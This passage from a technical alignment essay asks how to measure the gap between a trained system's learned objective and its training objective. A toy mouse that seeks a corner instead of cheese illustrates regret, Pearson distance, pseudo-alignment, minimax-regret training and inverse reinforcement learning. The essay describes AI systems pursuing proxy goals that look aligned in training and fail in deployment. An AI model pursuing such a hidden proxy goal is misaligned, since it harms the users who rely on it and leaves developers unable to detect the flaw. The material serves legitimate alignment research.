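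A distance that recognizes agents well may still predict harm poorly. The paper gives an upper bound on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does, but a distance calculated from sampled steps can't detect a reward on a step outside the sample. For example, it would miss the harmful Mirage reward that Gleave and colleagues built if the data left out the distant spot where that reward differs from the true one.

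For a mesa-objective, SRRD would help if g were a reward function and we had recovered its values for only some steps. It would not help with the tunnel if the mouse has no plan to go there, because more data wouldn't supply the missing score. The grid experiments also compared rewards only on the steps that both samples contained. If the shared steps differ between comparisons, the triangle inequality can fail, as it did when we left out outputs.

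### Reporting two numbers

We can avoid many of these choices by reporting two numbers instead of one distance. The first is the disagreement over the outputs the system can produce, measured by the Pearson distance. The second is the loss from missing plans, calculated as before.

The table compares this pair with the two distances for single choices. It includes the corner-seeking mouse, the mouse whose only plan leads to the door, and the capable mouse that has all four plans but undervalues the tunnel. The top-difference ranks missing outputs last.

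| Mouse and task | Hausdorff | Top-difference | Disagreement on shared outputs | Loss from missing outputs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeker, Task 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner-seeker, Task 2 | 1 | 17 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| Corner-seeker, wheel in the tunnel | 9 | 15 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Corner-seeker, cheese only in the tunnel | 0.3 | 19 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Door only, Task 2 | 1 or more | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
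| Capable mouse, Task 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The Hausdorff distance tracks regret well except when the cheese is only in the tunnel. There, the corner counts as a close substitute for the tunnel because the two are near each other. The top-difference separates good performance from bad in every row, but it can't show that the wheel matters more than the other losses.

A developer can tell from the pair of numbers, but not from a single distance, that the corner-seeker fails in Task 2 because of its preferences and in the wheel task because it lacks a plan. They might respond to the first problem by changing the training objective or the training tasks, and to the second by helping the system consider more plans.

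Neither the disagreement nor the loss is reliable alone. Anyone reporting the disagreement should also report how many outputs it covers, as the door-only mouse shows. The loss depends only on the best output. In Task 2 the tunnel is worth 0.5, but its absence does not add to the loss because the mouse has a plan for the middle, which is worth 1. If something blocked the middle, the loss would rise to 0.5.

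The pair also doesn't determine which of two systems is better when one has the larger disagreement and the other has the larger loss. Combining the two numbers into one score would require an exchange rate, as the hypograph distance does. A reader who sees both numbers can choose that rate, but the hypograph distance sets its rate implicitly by measuring the room in metres.

Some missing outputs should be left out of both numbers because no system could produce them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a distance that is zero when two reward functions differ only on an action in a situation no policy can reach. We therefore have to establish what the environment allows, not only what the system under study can do, before calculating either number.

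## How should disagreement be combined across tasks?

Leaving out the tunnel, the corner-seeking mouse has a Pearson distance of 0 in Task 1, where the cheese is in the corner, and 0.866 in Task 2, where the cheese is in the middle. Its regret is 0 in Task 1 and 1 in Task 2. To describe the mouse as a whole, we have to combine the numbers for the two tasks. If d(x) is the disagreement on task x, there are four obvious ways to do this:

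- **Training average:** the average of d(x) over the training distribution ν.
- **Deployment average:** the average of d(x) over a forecast of the tasks the system will face in use.
- **Worst task:** the largest d(x) on any task in X.
- **Worst distribution in a set:** the largest average of d(x) under any distribution that we consider plausible.

Suppose Task 2 makes up 1% of training and 90% of deployment. For the last method, suppose that we have no forecast but are confident that Task 2 will make up at most 20% of deployment.

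| Method | Pearson distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| Worst distribution with at most 20% Task 2 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Deployment average | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Worst task | 0.866 | 1 |

The same mouse can therefore look almost perfectly aligned or badly misaligned. In this example, being confident about the wrong limit also leads to a large error, because the 20% limit gives less than a quarter of the true deployment figure.

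If d is a pseudometric on each task, all four methods produce a pseudometric, as long as every comparison uses the same tasks and weights. The triangle inequality therefore still holds after combining tasks.

### Pseudo-alignment restated

We can restate Hubinger and colleagues' definitions using distances. A system is pseudo-aligned if its average distance is zero under the training distribution but positive under some other distribution. It is robustly aligned if its average distance is zero under every distribution over X. This is equivalent to a distance of zero on the worst task, since a distribution could put all its weight on any task where the objectives disagree. Both definitions assume that someone has extended u* to tasks that training never includes.

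The mouse's training average is 0.0087, so it narrowly fails to be pseudo-aligned by this definition. But training uses a finite sample. If developers draw 100 training tasks, there is a 37% chance that none of them is Task 2, in which case the mouse agrees with the base objective on all its training data.

Whether the training average is zero also depends on which distance measure is used. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same best policies in every training environment. In some other environment, every policy that is best for one goal performs very badly on the other.

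Two such goals have zero regret in training but can still have a positive Pearson distance there. For example, the scores (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0) favour the same output, but their Pearson distance is 0.26. If we could read g's scores, we might use the Pearson distance to detect a difference before it affected behaviour.

### Choosing the tasks to average over

Developers can estimate the average disagreement over the training distribution by sampling from it. However, this average gives little weight to rare tasks, and some systems train on several distributions in turn.

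Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained some of the agents in a second stage with a different object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. In an average over the tasks from both stages, each task's weight would be the same in either order, so we can't use those weights to predict the agent's preferences.

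To test what the agents had learned, Brown and Young placed them in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. They then used a KL divergence, averaged over environments, to measure how well their model predicted the agents' choices.

A similar average could measure the distance from a base objective, but it would need careful interpretation. Each object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs. For an agent trained to reach one object, the original reward is the same for both objects in each of the other 253 pairs. An equal-weight average would therefore mostly measure how strongly the agent preferred one object over another when its training had rewarded neither.

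### Keeping track of the stakes

Averaging regret over the training distribution has a useful property. The best possible system chooses the best output on every task, so

average regret = E[max u*(x)(o)] − E[u*(x)(m(x))] = max f − f(m)

The average regret is therefore the gap between the system's base score and the best possible base score. For the mouse, this is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Regret keeps f's weighting, so a task matters more if it is more common or has more base utility at stake.

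Averaging normalized distances accounts for how likely each task is but ignores how much reward is at stake. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the middle contains a crumb worth 1 in one task and a wheel of cheese worth 100 in the other. One mouse misses only the crumb, and another misses only the wheel. If each mouse goes to the corner in the task it gets wrong, as before, and shares the base objective's preferences in the other task, both have an average Pearson distance of 0.433, but their average regrets are 0.5 and 50, respectively.

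We can restore the stakes by multiplying each task's Pearson distance by s(x), the standard deviation of the base utilities on that task. The two mice then score 0.20 and 20.4. The earlier bound on regret for a single task also carries over to averages:

average regret ≤ 2√(2/p) · E[s(x) d(x)]

Here p is a lower limit on the weight of any output on any task. For the corner-seeking mouse in deployment, the bound is 1.8 and the actual average regret is 0.9.

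Pooling the scores from all tasks into one list and normalizing once would make sense only if g had common units across tasks, which separate searches don't provide. With equal weights, pooling gives the corner-seeker a Pearson distance of 0.61. Multiplying g by 1,000 in Task 2 alone raises the distance to 0.81, and doing so in Task 1 alone lowers it to 0.43, though neither change affects the mouse's behaviour.

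The stakes also matter when we look for the worst task. If two objectives rank the outputs in opposite order, their Pearson distance can be 1 even if the mouse could lose at most a thousandth of a crumb. The largest regret is a better guide to where the mouse does the most harm.

### Between the average and the worst case

People who plan under uncertainty also have to choose between minimizing the average loss and preparing for the worst case. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that minimizing the average loss requires a known probability distribution, which is often unrealistic. Preparing for the worst case avoids this requirement, but it can be too conservative because it treats every case under consideration alike.

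Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise that minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", the set of distributions consistent with what the planner knows. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand.

A common kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution, such as the training distribution. A radius of zero around the training distribution gives the average disagreement over that distribution, while a set that includes every distribution over X gives the disagreement on the worst task.

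One way to measure the radius is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same set of tasks. Within a radius of δ, the average regret can rise by at most δ times the gap between the largest and smallest regrets. For the mouse, a radius of 0.1 raises the worst average regret from 0.01 to 0.11. The deployment distribution in our example is 0.89 away from the training distribution, so only a very large radius would include it.

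Some measures of distance can't account for tasks that training omitted. If Task 2 has a probability of zero in training, the KL divergence from any distribution that includes it to the training distribution is infinite. An ambiguity set with a finite KL radius would therefore exclude Task 2, and a test using that set would miss the mouse's mistake. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between tasks, such as by how far the cheese has moved.

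We could also report the average regret over the worst 5% of tasks. In training, Task 2 makes up one fifth of that 5%, so the mouse's average is 0.2. This equals the worst average over all distributions that make no task more than 20 times as likely as in training. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general version of this result, which expresses a broad class of risk measures as worst-case averages over particular sets of distributions. The worst 5% still can't include a task that never occurs in training.

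Another approach is to divide the data into groups and look at the one where the network performs worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trained networks this way. With strong regularization, which discourages fitting the training data too closely, accuracy on the worst group improved significantly while average accuracy fell slightly. The method could keep networks from learning misleading correlations that the researchers had specified in advance.

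A group of mazes with the cheese away from the corner would show that the mouse seeks the corner. But someone has to suspect that the cheese's location matters before creating that group. The paper's supplementary experiments suggest that imperfectly chosen groups can still work, but the paper leaves shifts beyond the chosen groups to future research.

### Why worst-case regret covers every distribution

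*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training for the best average score with training for the smallest worst-case regret. The paper studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. The results apply to any policy, whether or not the agent searches internally.

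They call tasks "levels". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than C. The definitions treat the two goals differently because they test whether pursuing the proxy hurts performance on the true goal. If C is above zero, some levels may fit neither definition, because a policy that is best for the proxy can fall short on the true goal, but never by more than C.

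For a mouse whose proxy is "go to the corner", Task 1 is non-distinguishing, and Task 2 is C-distinguishing for any C below 1.

A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift occurs when C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. In our example, α is 0.01 and β is 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about such shifts.

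Training for the average can fail. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may return any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than βC there, as measured by the true goal.

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With a tolerance of 0.01, training could therefore return the corner-seeking mouse, which loses 0.9 on average in deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, because it makes no assumptions about which acceptable policies training tends to find.

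Training for the smallest worst-case regret cannot fail in this way. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best under any distribution over the same levels.

In this theorem, policies can observe which level they are in, so one policy can act optimally on every level. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's regret is at most ε on each level. Its average regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average score. Average regret can't exceed the largest regret, so this gap is also at most ε.

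Conversely, a policy that scores within ε of the best under every distribution must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. So worst-case regret is the right quantity to measure if we want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a forecast. But our search may miss the worst level. If the worst level we find has a regret of ε, and one we missed could be worse by at most δ, we can guarantee only a regret of at most ε + δ.

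### Hidden information and impossible tasks

The guarantee is weaker when a system can't tell which task it faces. Suppose the mouse must choose between the corner and the middle before seeing the cheese. Choosing each with equal probability gives a regret of 0.5 in both tasks, the smallest possible worst case. But if 90% of deployment tasks have cheese in the middle, always going there gives an average regret of 0.1.

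The mouse that chooses at random has a regret of 0.5 in deployment. It falls short of the best available policy by 0.4, and the other 0.1 is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this kind of unavoidable regret to their bound for partly hidden levels. So if we use regret to judge an objective, we have to separate out the losses that come from missing information.

The measure should also use worst-case regret rather than the worst score. If a wall blocks the cheese in some maze, every mouse scores 0 there, so the lowest score is the same for a mouse that pursues cheese as for one that pursues the corner. Regret avoids this problem because it subtracts the mouse's score from the best possible score, which is also 0 in this maze.

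Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the lowest scores. Under most training distributions, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable mazes, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

### What happened in three grid worlds

The main experiments used three mazes with different proxies. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is reaching the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. In Cheese on a Dish, it is reaching a dish that usually holds the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, each of which requires a key, and the proxy also rewards collecting keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that seeks keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

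The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1. Agents trained the ordinary way, on levels drawn at random from this mixture, misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents still performed well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy when they failed, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

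Regret-based training estimates the agent's regret on each level, stores the levels with the highest estimates, and trains on those. The simpler of the two methods tested, PLR⊥, can store only levels it has already encountered. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could produce a distinguishing level only from another distinguishing level.

Estimating regret requires the best possible score on a level. The researchers either calculated this score exactly or used the best score the agent had achieved there. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exactly calculated best scores was robust in all three worlds, even when distinguishing levels made up 1 in 100,000.

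The weaker combinations failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. If none appears in the sample, there are none to store or copy. In another experiment, ACCEL succeeded even when training contained no such levels, because its edits could create them.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so its best past score can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low on the levels that matter most. Anyone measuring a finished system's regret would have the same problem if they didn't know how well a better system could do.

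Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents given ordinary training at a share of 0.001 gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The way the maze was presented to the agent also mattered. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiment, six input channels showed the dish and one showed the cheese. When only one channel showed the dish, ordinary training was somewhat robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. The training distribution had not changed, so that share alone doesn't determine which goal an agent learns.

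The researchers tested agents from regret-based training on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, and even some of the better agents failed at particular positions. An agent that failed completely at one position and succeeded everywhere else would have an average regret below 1%, but its worst-case regret would be large.

In these experiments, the researchers could train on distinguishing levels once they found them, and the reward correctly favoured the true goal on those levels. We may not have these advantages with other systems. If the reward is wrong or undefined on the rare tasks, we can't learn what the system should have done by searching for high regret.

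### A distance between whole learning problems

All these methods assume that both objectives score the same outputs on the same tasks. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2025) defines the Risk distance, which doesn't require this. It compares whole supervised learning problems, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. This raises the question of whether it could compare f and g when we don't know the output map φ, which turns the mouse's plans into outputs.

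A problem in their sense has five parts: a set of inputs, a set of responses, a joint probability distribution over inputs and correct responses, a loss function, and a set of rules that predict a response from an input. To compare two problems, we match their cases and their rules:

- Matching the cases works like moving piles of sand. Each case in one problem has an amount of probability, which we can divide among cases in the other problem until every case there has the right amount. Mathematicians call the study of such plans optimal transport.
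- Matching the rules means giving every rule in each problem at least one partner in the other.

The Risk distance is

d_R = min over matchings of [ max over paired rules h, h′ of E|ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h′(x′), y′)| ]

where x and x′ are matched inputs, y and y′ are their correct responses, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the two loss functions. (With infinitely many matchings or rules, the minimum and maximum become limits.) The distance is small if we can match the problems so that partner rules have similar losses on matched cases. It averages over cases but takes the worst pair of rules. Mémoli and colleagues also define a version that averages over rules, which requires a weight for each rule.

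The Risk distance is a pseudometric. Two problems are at distance zero if they differ only in irrelevant ways, such as when one has an extra label that its loss function treats as identical to another. If two problems are within ε of each other, their lowest achievable average losses differ by at most ε. Adding a constant to the loss or rescaling it therefore has to change the distance, so g's arbitrary units would still be a problem.

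The Risk distance has a more serious problem when applied to the mouse. The base loss is 1 minus the amount of cheese, the mesa-loss is 1 minus g's score, and each rule assigns the corner, the middle or the door to each task. We can pair each rule in the base problem with the rule in the mesa-problem that makes the same choice in Task 1 but swaps the corner and the middle in Task 2. This pairs "follow the cheese", which has zero base loss in both tasks, with "always go to the corner", which has zero mesa-loss in both. Every other pair also has equal losses, so the Risk distance is zero even though the mouse misses all the cheese in Task 2.

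The distance is zero because the two problems have the same structure. In each task, one place is right and the other two are wrong. The definition does not require the right place to be the same in both problems.

The Risk distance can also match different tasks with each other. If we keep the base loss and change only the share of Task 2, from 1% in training to 90% in deployment, the Risk distance is 0.09. The best matching mostly pairs Task 1 in training with Task 2 in deployment, because each is the more common task in its setting. Mémoli and colleagues prove that changing only the distribution moves a problem by at most the largest possible loss times the total variation distance, which gives a limit of 0.89 here. The actual distance is far smaller because the matching can pair Task 1 with Task 2.

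Suppose instead that we require each task to match itself and each rule to match the rule that gives the same outputs. For the corner-seeking mouse, the worst average difference in loss is then 0.01 in training and 0.9 in deployment. These results are sensible, but we have to know φ to match the mouse's plans with outputs this way.

Choosing the matching freely does avoid infinite scores for missing outputs. If the base problem includes the tunnel, which is worth 0.5 in Task 2, and the mouse has no plan for it, the Risk distance in deployment is 0.45. But the result is then more misleading, because the missing plan adds 0.45 while the mouse's preference for the corner adds nothing.

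The Risk distance is also hard to compute. Mémoli and colleagues prove that deciding whether it is zero is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, even when there are finitely many inputs and responses. They intend the distance mainly for proving limits on how much noise, biased data or an approximate loss can change a problem.

They also suggest that the best matching might serve as a dictionary between two problems. In Task 2, the mouse's dictionary would translate "go to the middle" in the base problem as "go to the corner" in the mesa-problem. Only someone who knew φ could check the translation and see that these are different places.

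## How can the distance be estimated when the learned objective cannot be read off?

To calculate a distance from u* to u_m, we need the scores that make up u_m. For most trained systems, nobody can read these scores out of the network. Researchers have to infer them from the system's behaviour, or from what happens when they change its internals or beliefs.

### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's rewards from its actions. It always relies on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its rewards into actions. The simplest model is that the agent always picks the option it scores highest. Ignoring the tunnel, if we apply this model to the corner-seeking mouse, we learn only that it scores the corner above the middle and the door. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) for the corner, the middle and the door both fit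 its behaviour. In Task 2, where the cheese is in the middle, the first set of scores has a Pearson distance of 0.54 from the base utility, and the second has a distance of almost 1.

Behaviour therefore gives only a range of distances. After we subtract the means, the lists that rank the corner first fill a 120-degree wedge centred on (1, 0, 0). In Task 1 the base utility lies at the centre of this wedge, so the angle between the two objectives is at most 60 degrees and the Pearson distance is between 0 and 0.5. In Task 2 the angle is at least 60 degrees and the distance is between 0.5 and 1.

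Skalse and Abate define the diameter of a set of reward functions as the largest distance between any two of them. By the triangle inequality, our range of distances from the base objective can't be wider than the diameter of the set of objectives that fit the behaviour. For the mouse, the diameter is 0.866 and each range is 0.5 wide.

An agent's mistakes can narrow the range of possible distances. Suppose another mouse is a Boltzmann chooser, and in Task 2 it goes to the corner 50% of the time, the middle 30% and the door 20%. Taking logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies gives its scores as (0.92, 0.41, 0), up to an added constant and a change of scale. The Pearson distance doesn't depend on the constant or the scale, so it has a single value, 0.73.

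Similar results hold for rewards that accrue over many steps. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. The set of compatible rewards therefore has a STARC diameter of 0 in the environment where we observed the agent. If the agent always acts optimally, the diameter can be greater than 0, except in an environment with one state and two actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces part of the Boltzmann result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that people's choice probabilities determine their utilities only up to a potential.

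Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who tries to match an agent's best action in a single repeated choice. Each time, the observer guesses that the agent values only the action it took last. The observer's total regret then exceeds the limit on the agent's own regret by at most 1, even though the guess ignores every other preference.

### What changes outside the observed environment

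The diameter of 0 applies only to the environment where we observed the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the probabilities of what follows each action raises the diameter to 1, its maximum. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided that actions affect what happens next.

A tiny change can have such a large effect because of S′-redistribution. If an action lands the mouse in the corner or the middle with equal probability, adding K to the reward for the middle and subtracting K from the reward for the corner doesn't change what the mouse does, so we can't infer K from its behaviour. If the probability of landing in the middle then rises to 50.1%, the action's average reward changes by 0.501K − 0.499K = 0.002K. If K is 1 million, the average reward rises by 2,000, enough to outweigh any ordinary reward, and if K is −1 million, it falls by the same amount.

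This is a worst case, and training seems unlikely to produce enormous rewards that cancel out so exactly. If K is at most 10, the same change in the floor affects the average by at most 0.02. But this limit on K is an assumption about the mouse's objective, and we can't check it by watching the mouse on the original floor. Watching the mouse on several floors would help more. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

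### When the behavioural model is wrong

The estimate of 0.73 also depends on why the second mouse makes mistakes. It may value only the corner, and visit the middle more often than the door because the middle is easier to reach by accident. Its scores would then be (1, 0, 0), and the true distance would be 0.866. We can't tell from the frequencies alone whether this is the case.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors of this kind are harmless. If we use the Boltzmann model to infer how an agent ranks all policies, we can be wrong about how random the agent is, but not about anything else. If we only want to know which policies are best, the model still works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If we assume the agent chooses perfectly, no such error is harmless. With any of these models, if we are even slightly wrong about the discount factor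 or about what follows each action, we can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on the STARC scale.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also cause large errors in the estimated distance. An agent that barely prefers left to right might go left 50.1% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preference goes left 49.9% of the time. Their objectives are as far apart as possible, but it would take about a million observations to distinguish either agent from one that chose at random. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof that this problem can occur relies on agents with very weak preferences, which may be rare.

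Researchers have applied IRL to language models too. *IR³* (2026) tries to reconstruct the reward behind a model's training from human feedback by comparing the model with an earlier version. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response τ to a prompt x by e^R and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, so that

R(x, τ) = ln( π_trained(τ | x) / π_earlier(τ | x) ) + ln Z(x)

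where Z(x) is the rescaling factor for that prompt. If training raised one response from 1% to 4% and another from 1% to 2%, their rewards differ by ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. In practice, the method trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others come from the earlier version.

Several reward functions can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce this ambiguity by using failures to learn the reward, instead of treating all pairs of responses alike. Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward would describe how training changed the model's behaviour, and we would still need other evidence that the model searches for responses with a high R.

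### How well an objective predicts behaviour

We can also choose an objective and measure how well it predicts what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

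To calculate MEG for a utility function U, we first list the levels of average utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, we find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, without adding any other assumptions about their behaviour. When the system makes a single choice, they are Boltzmann policies π_β, one for each value of β. We then find the policy that best predicts the system's actual choices and compare it with a uniform guess:

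MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n) ]

Here a is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and E averages over the system's actual behaviour. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for each one.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A Boltzmann policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then

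0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so this mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, because an infinite β predicts its behaviour with certainty.

Multiplying U by 2 doesn't change MEG, because halving β gives the same predictions. The arbitrary units of g therefore don't affect MEG. MEG is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't influence.

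Comparing the scores of two objectives gives a rough substitute for a distance. For the corner-seeking mouse, we can compare the scores of "it wants the corner" and "it wants the cheese", again leaving out the tunnel.

| Share of tasks with cheese in the middle | MEG for the corner | MEG for the cheese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

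When 1% of tasks have cheese in the middle, each choice is on average only about 6% more probable under the corner hypothesis than under the cheese hypothesis. At 50%, each choice is nearly three times as probable, so a few observations are enough to favour the corner hypothesis.

In the last row, the mouse gets the least cheese but scores higher for cheese than it does at 50%, because β can be negative. A mouse that avoids cheese is as predictable as one that seeks it, so a system that minimizes a utility scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest correcting this by making the score negative if the system does worse than random choice. A random mouse would find the cheese a third of the time and the mouse in the last row finds it 10% of the time, so its score becomes −0.15 and the difference rises to 1.25.

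For a fixed system, the absolute difference between two objectives' scores is a pseudometric. But it is zero for any two objectives that predict the system equally well, which without the correction includes "reach the corner" and "avoid the corner". Because MEG uses only behaviour, a mouse that follows a fixed list of responses scores the same as one that behaves identically but searches. We can therefore use MEG to determine which objective describes the behaviour better, but not whether the system has a mesa-objective.

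Our list might also leave out the right objective. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to whole classes of utility functions by adding the policies for every function in the class. However, a larger class is more likely to contain a function that fits the behaviour by chance.

### Replacing the goal

The goal swap that a commenter proposed on *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* changes the system itself. It measures how f changes when another goal g′ replaces g and the search stays the same:

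gain = f(m with g′) − f(m)

If the gain is positive, the commenter would say that g isn't fully aligned with f. When Tasks 1 and 2 are equally likely, changing the mouse's goal from reaching the corner to getting the cheese raises f from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. In the task with a wheel of cheese in the tunnel, the gain is zero because the mouse still has no plan for the tunnel. The test therefore measures how much the mouse's goal lowers f, given the plans it has, but not how much the missing plans lower it.

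The commenter admits that this relies on two questionable assumptions. One is that we can separate the part of f that depends on outputs from the other parts, such as a penalty on running time. The other is that we can separate the goal from the search.

If the second assumption fails, the test can miss a misaligned goal. A planner trained to reach the corner may have learned to discard plans for the middle early in its search. Giving it the goal of getting cheese would then change nothing, so the original goal would appear harmless.

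The test can also indicate a flaw in a perfect goal. A mouse that wants exactly what f rewards but always stops one place past its target would get more cheese if its goal were the place just before the cheese. The gain is positive, but the error is in how the mouse carries out its plans. We can avoid this mistake by using only the base utility as g′, because the gain is then zero if the mouse already has that goal. But this requires expressing the base utility in the terms the mouse's planner uses.

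Another measure, which doesn't require replacing anything, is the system's average improvement on f divided by its average improvement on g as it gets better at achieving its own objective. For the corner-seeking mouse, this ratio is 1 in Task 1, where each extra point of g brings one extra piece of cheese, and 0 in Task 2. Multiplying g by 10 reduces the first ratio to 0.1, so a single ratio means little. Checking whether the ratio stays the same across tasks is more informative.

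We can even apply the ratio to gradient descent, treating the developer as the outer optimizer and the training procedure as the inner one. The developer wants a low loss L, a measure of the network's errors. Gradient descent stops when every gradient is zero, so we might guess that its own objective is to minimize G, the total size of the gradients. The ratio is then

α = lim Σ (L(t) − L(0)) / Σ (G(t) − G(0))

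where the sums run over training steps t, and we take the limit as training continues. Suppose two runs both start with a loss of 10 and a G of 4, and both reach a G of 0. One settles at a loss of 2 and the other at a loss of 6. Their ratios are −8/−4 = 2 and −4/−4 = 1, so the first run appears better aligned with what the developer wants.

But gradient descent doesn't minimize G. Near a peak in the loss, where gradients are tiny, it moves away to where they are larger, whereas a procedure that minimized gradient size would move towards the peak. So we can't identify a process's objective just from where it stops, and a ratio based on the wrong objective is weak evidence about alignment.

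### Networks whose objective researchers have found

In some small networks, researchers have been able to identify an internal objective. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. They found that the networks fit a small model to each sequence as they read it. The internal objective is to minimize

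L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φ s_k‖²

where s_k is the kth item, Φ is a matrix that predicts each item from the one before, and the sum covers the items read so far. In networks with a single simplified layer, the learned computation is almost exactly one step of gradient descent on this objective. The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Their errors closely match those of a multi-step version of the procedure, and their internal activations contain the quantities that it would compute.

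Here we know all the parts of our construction. The candidates in Σ are the possible matrices Φ, g is −L_t, and the output map turns Φ into the prediction Φs_t. If the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, then Φ is a single number and L_t is (5/2)(2 − Φ)². To output o, the network needs Φ = o/4, so

u_m(o) = −(5/32)(8 − o)²

If the next item is in fact 8, the base utility is −½(8 − o)². The two utilities are positive multiples of each other, so their Pearson distance is 0.

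Yet the network's output may be far from 8. One step of gradient descent from Φ = 0, with a step size of 0.1, gives Φ = 1 and a prediction of 4. An observer who assumed that the network always produces the output its objective ranks highest would wrongly conclude that this output is 4. The trained network uses a better starting point and step size than this, but a single step still won't generally reach the best Φ.

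The researchers then gave the transformers a kind of task they had not been trained on. The sequences alternated between inputs and answers, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, where each answer is twice its input. The networks had learned to pair every item with the next one, so they also treated 3 as the answer to 2. The multiplier that best fits all three pairs is 26/14, or about 1.86, instead of 2. An objective that worked well on the training sequences was therefore slightly wrong for the new task, and the researchers could trace the error to specific false pairs.

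Taufeeque and colleagues object that predicting numbers this way isn't agentic behaviour. They present their Sokoban network as an agentic mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function stored in the channels that represent its plans. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a 14-step route earns 0.4 less than a 10-step route to the same result. But the values in the channels don't record the length of a plan.

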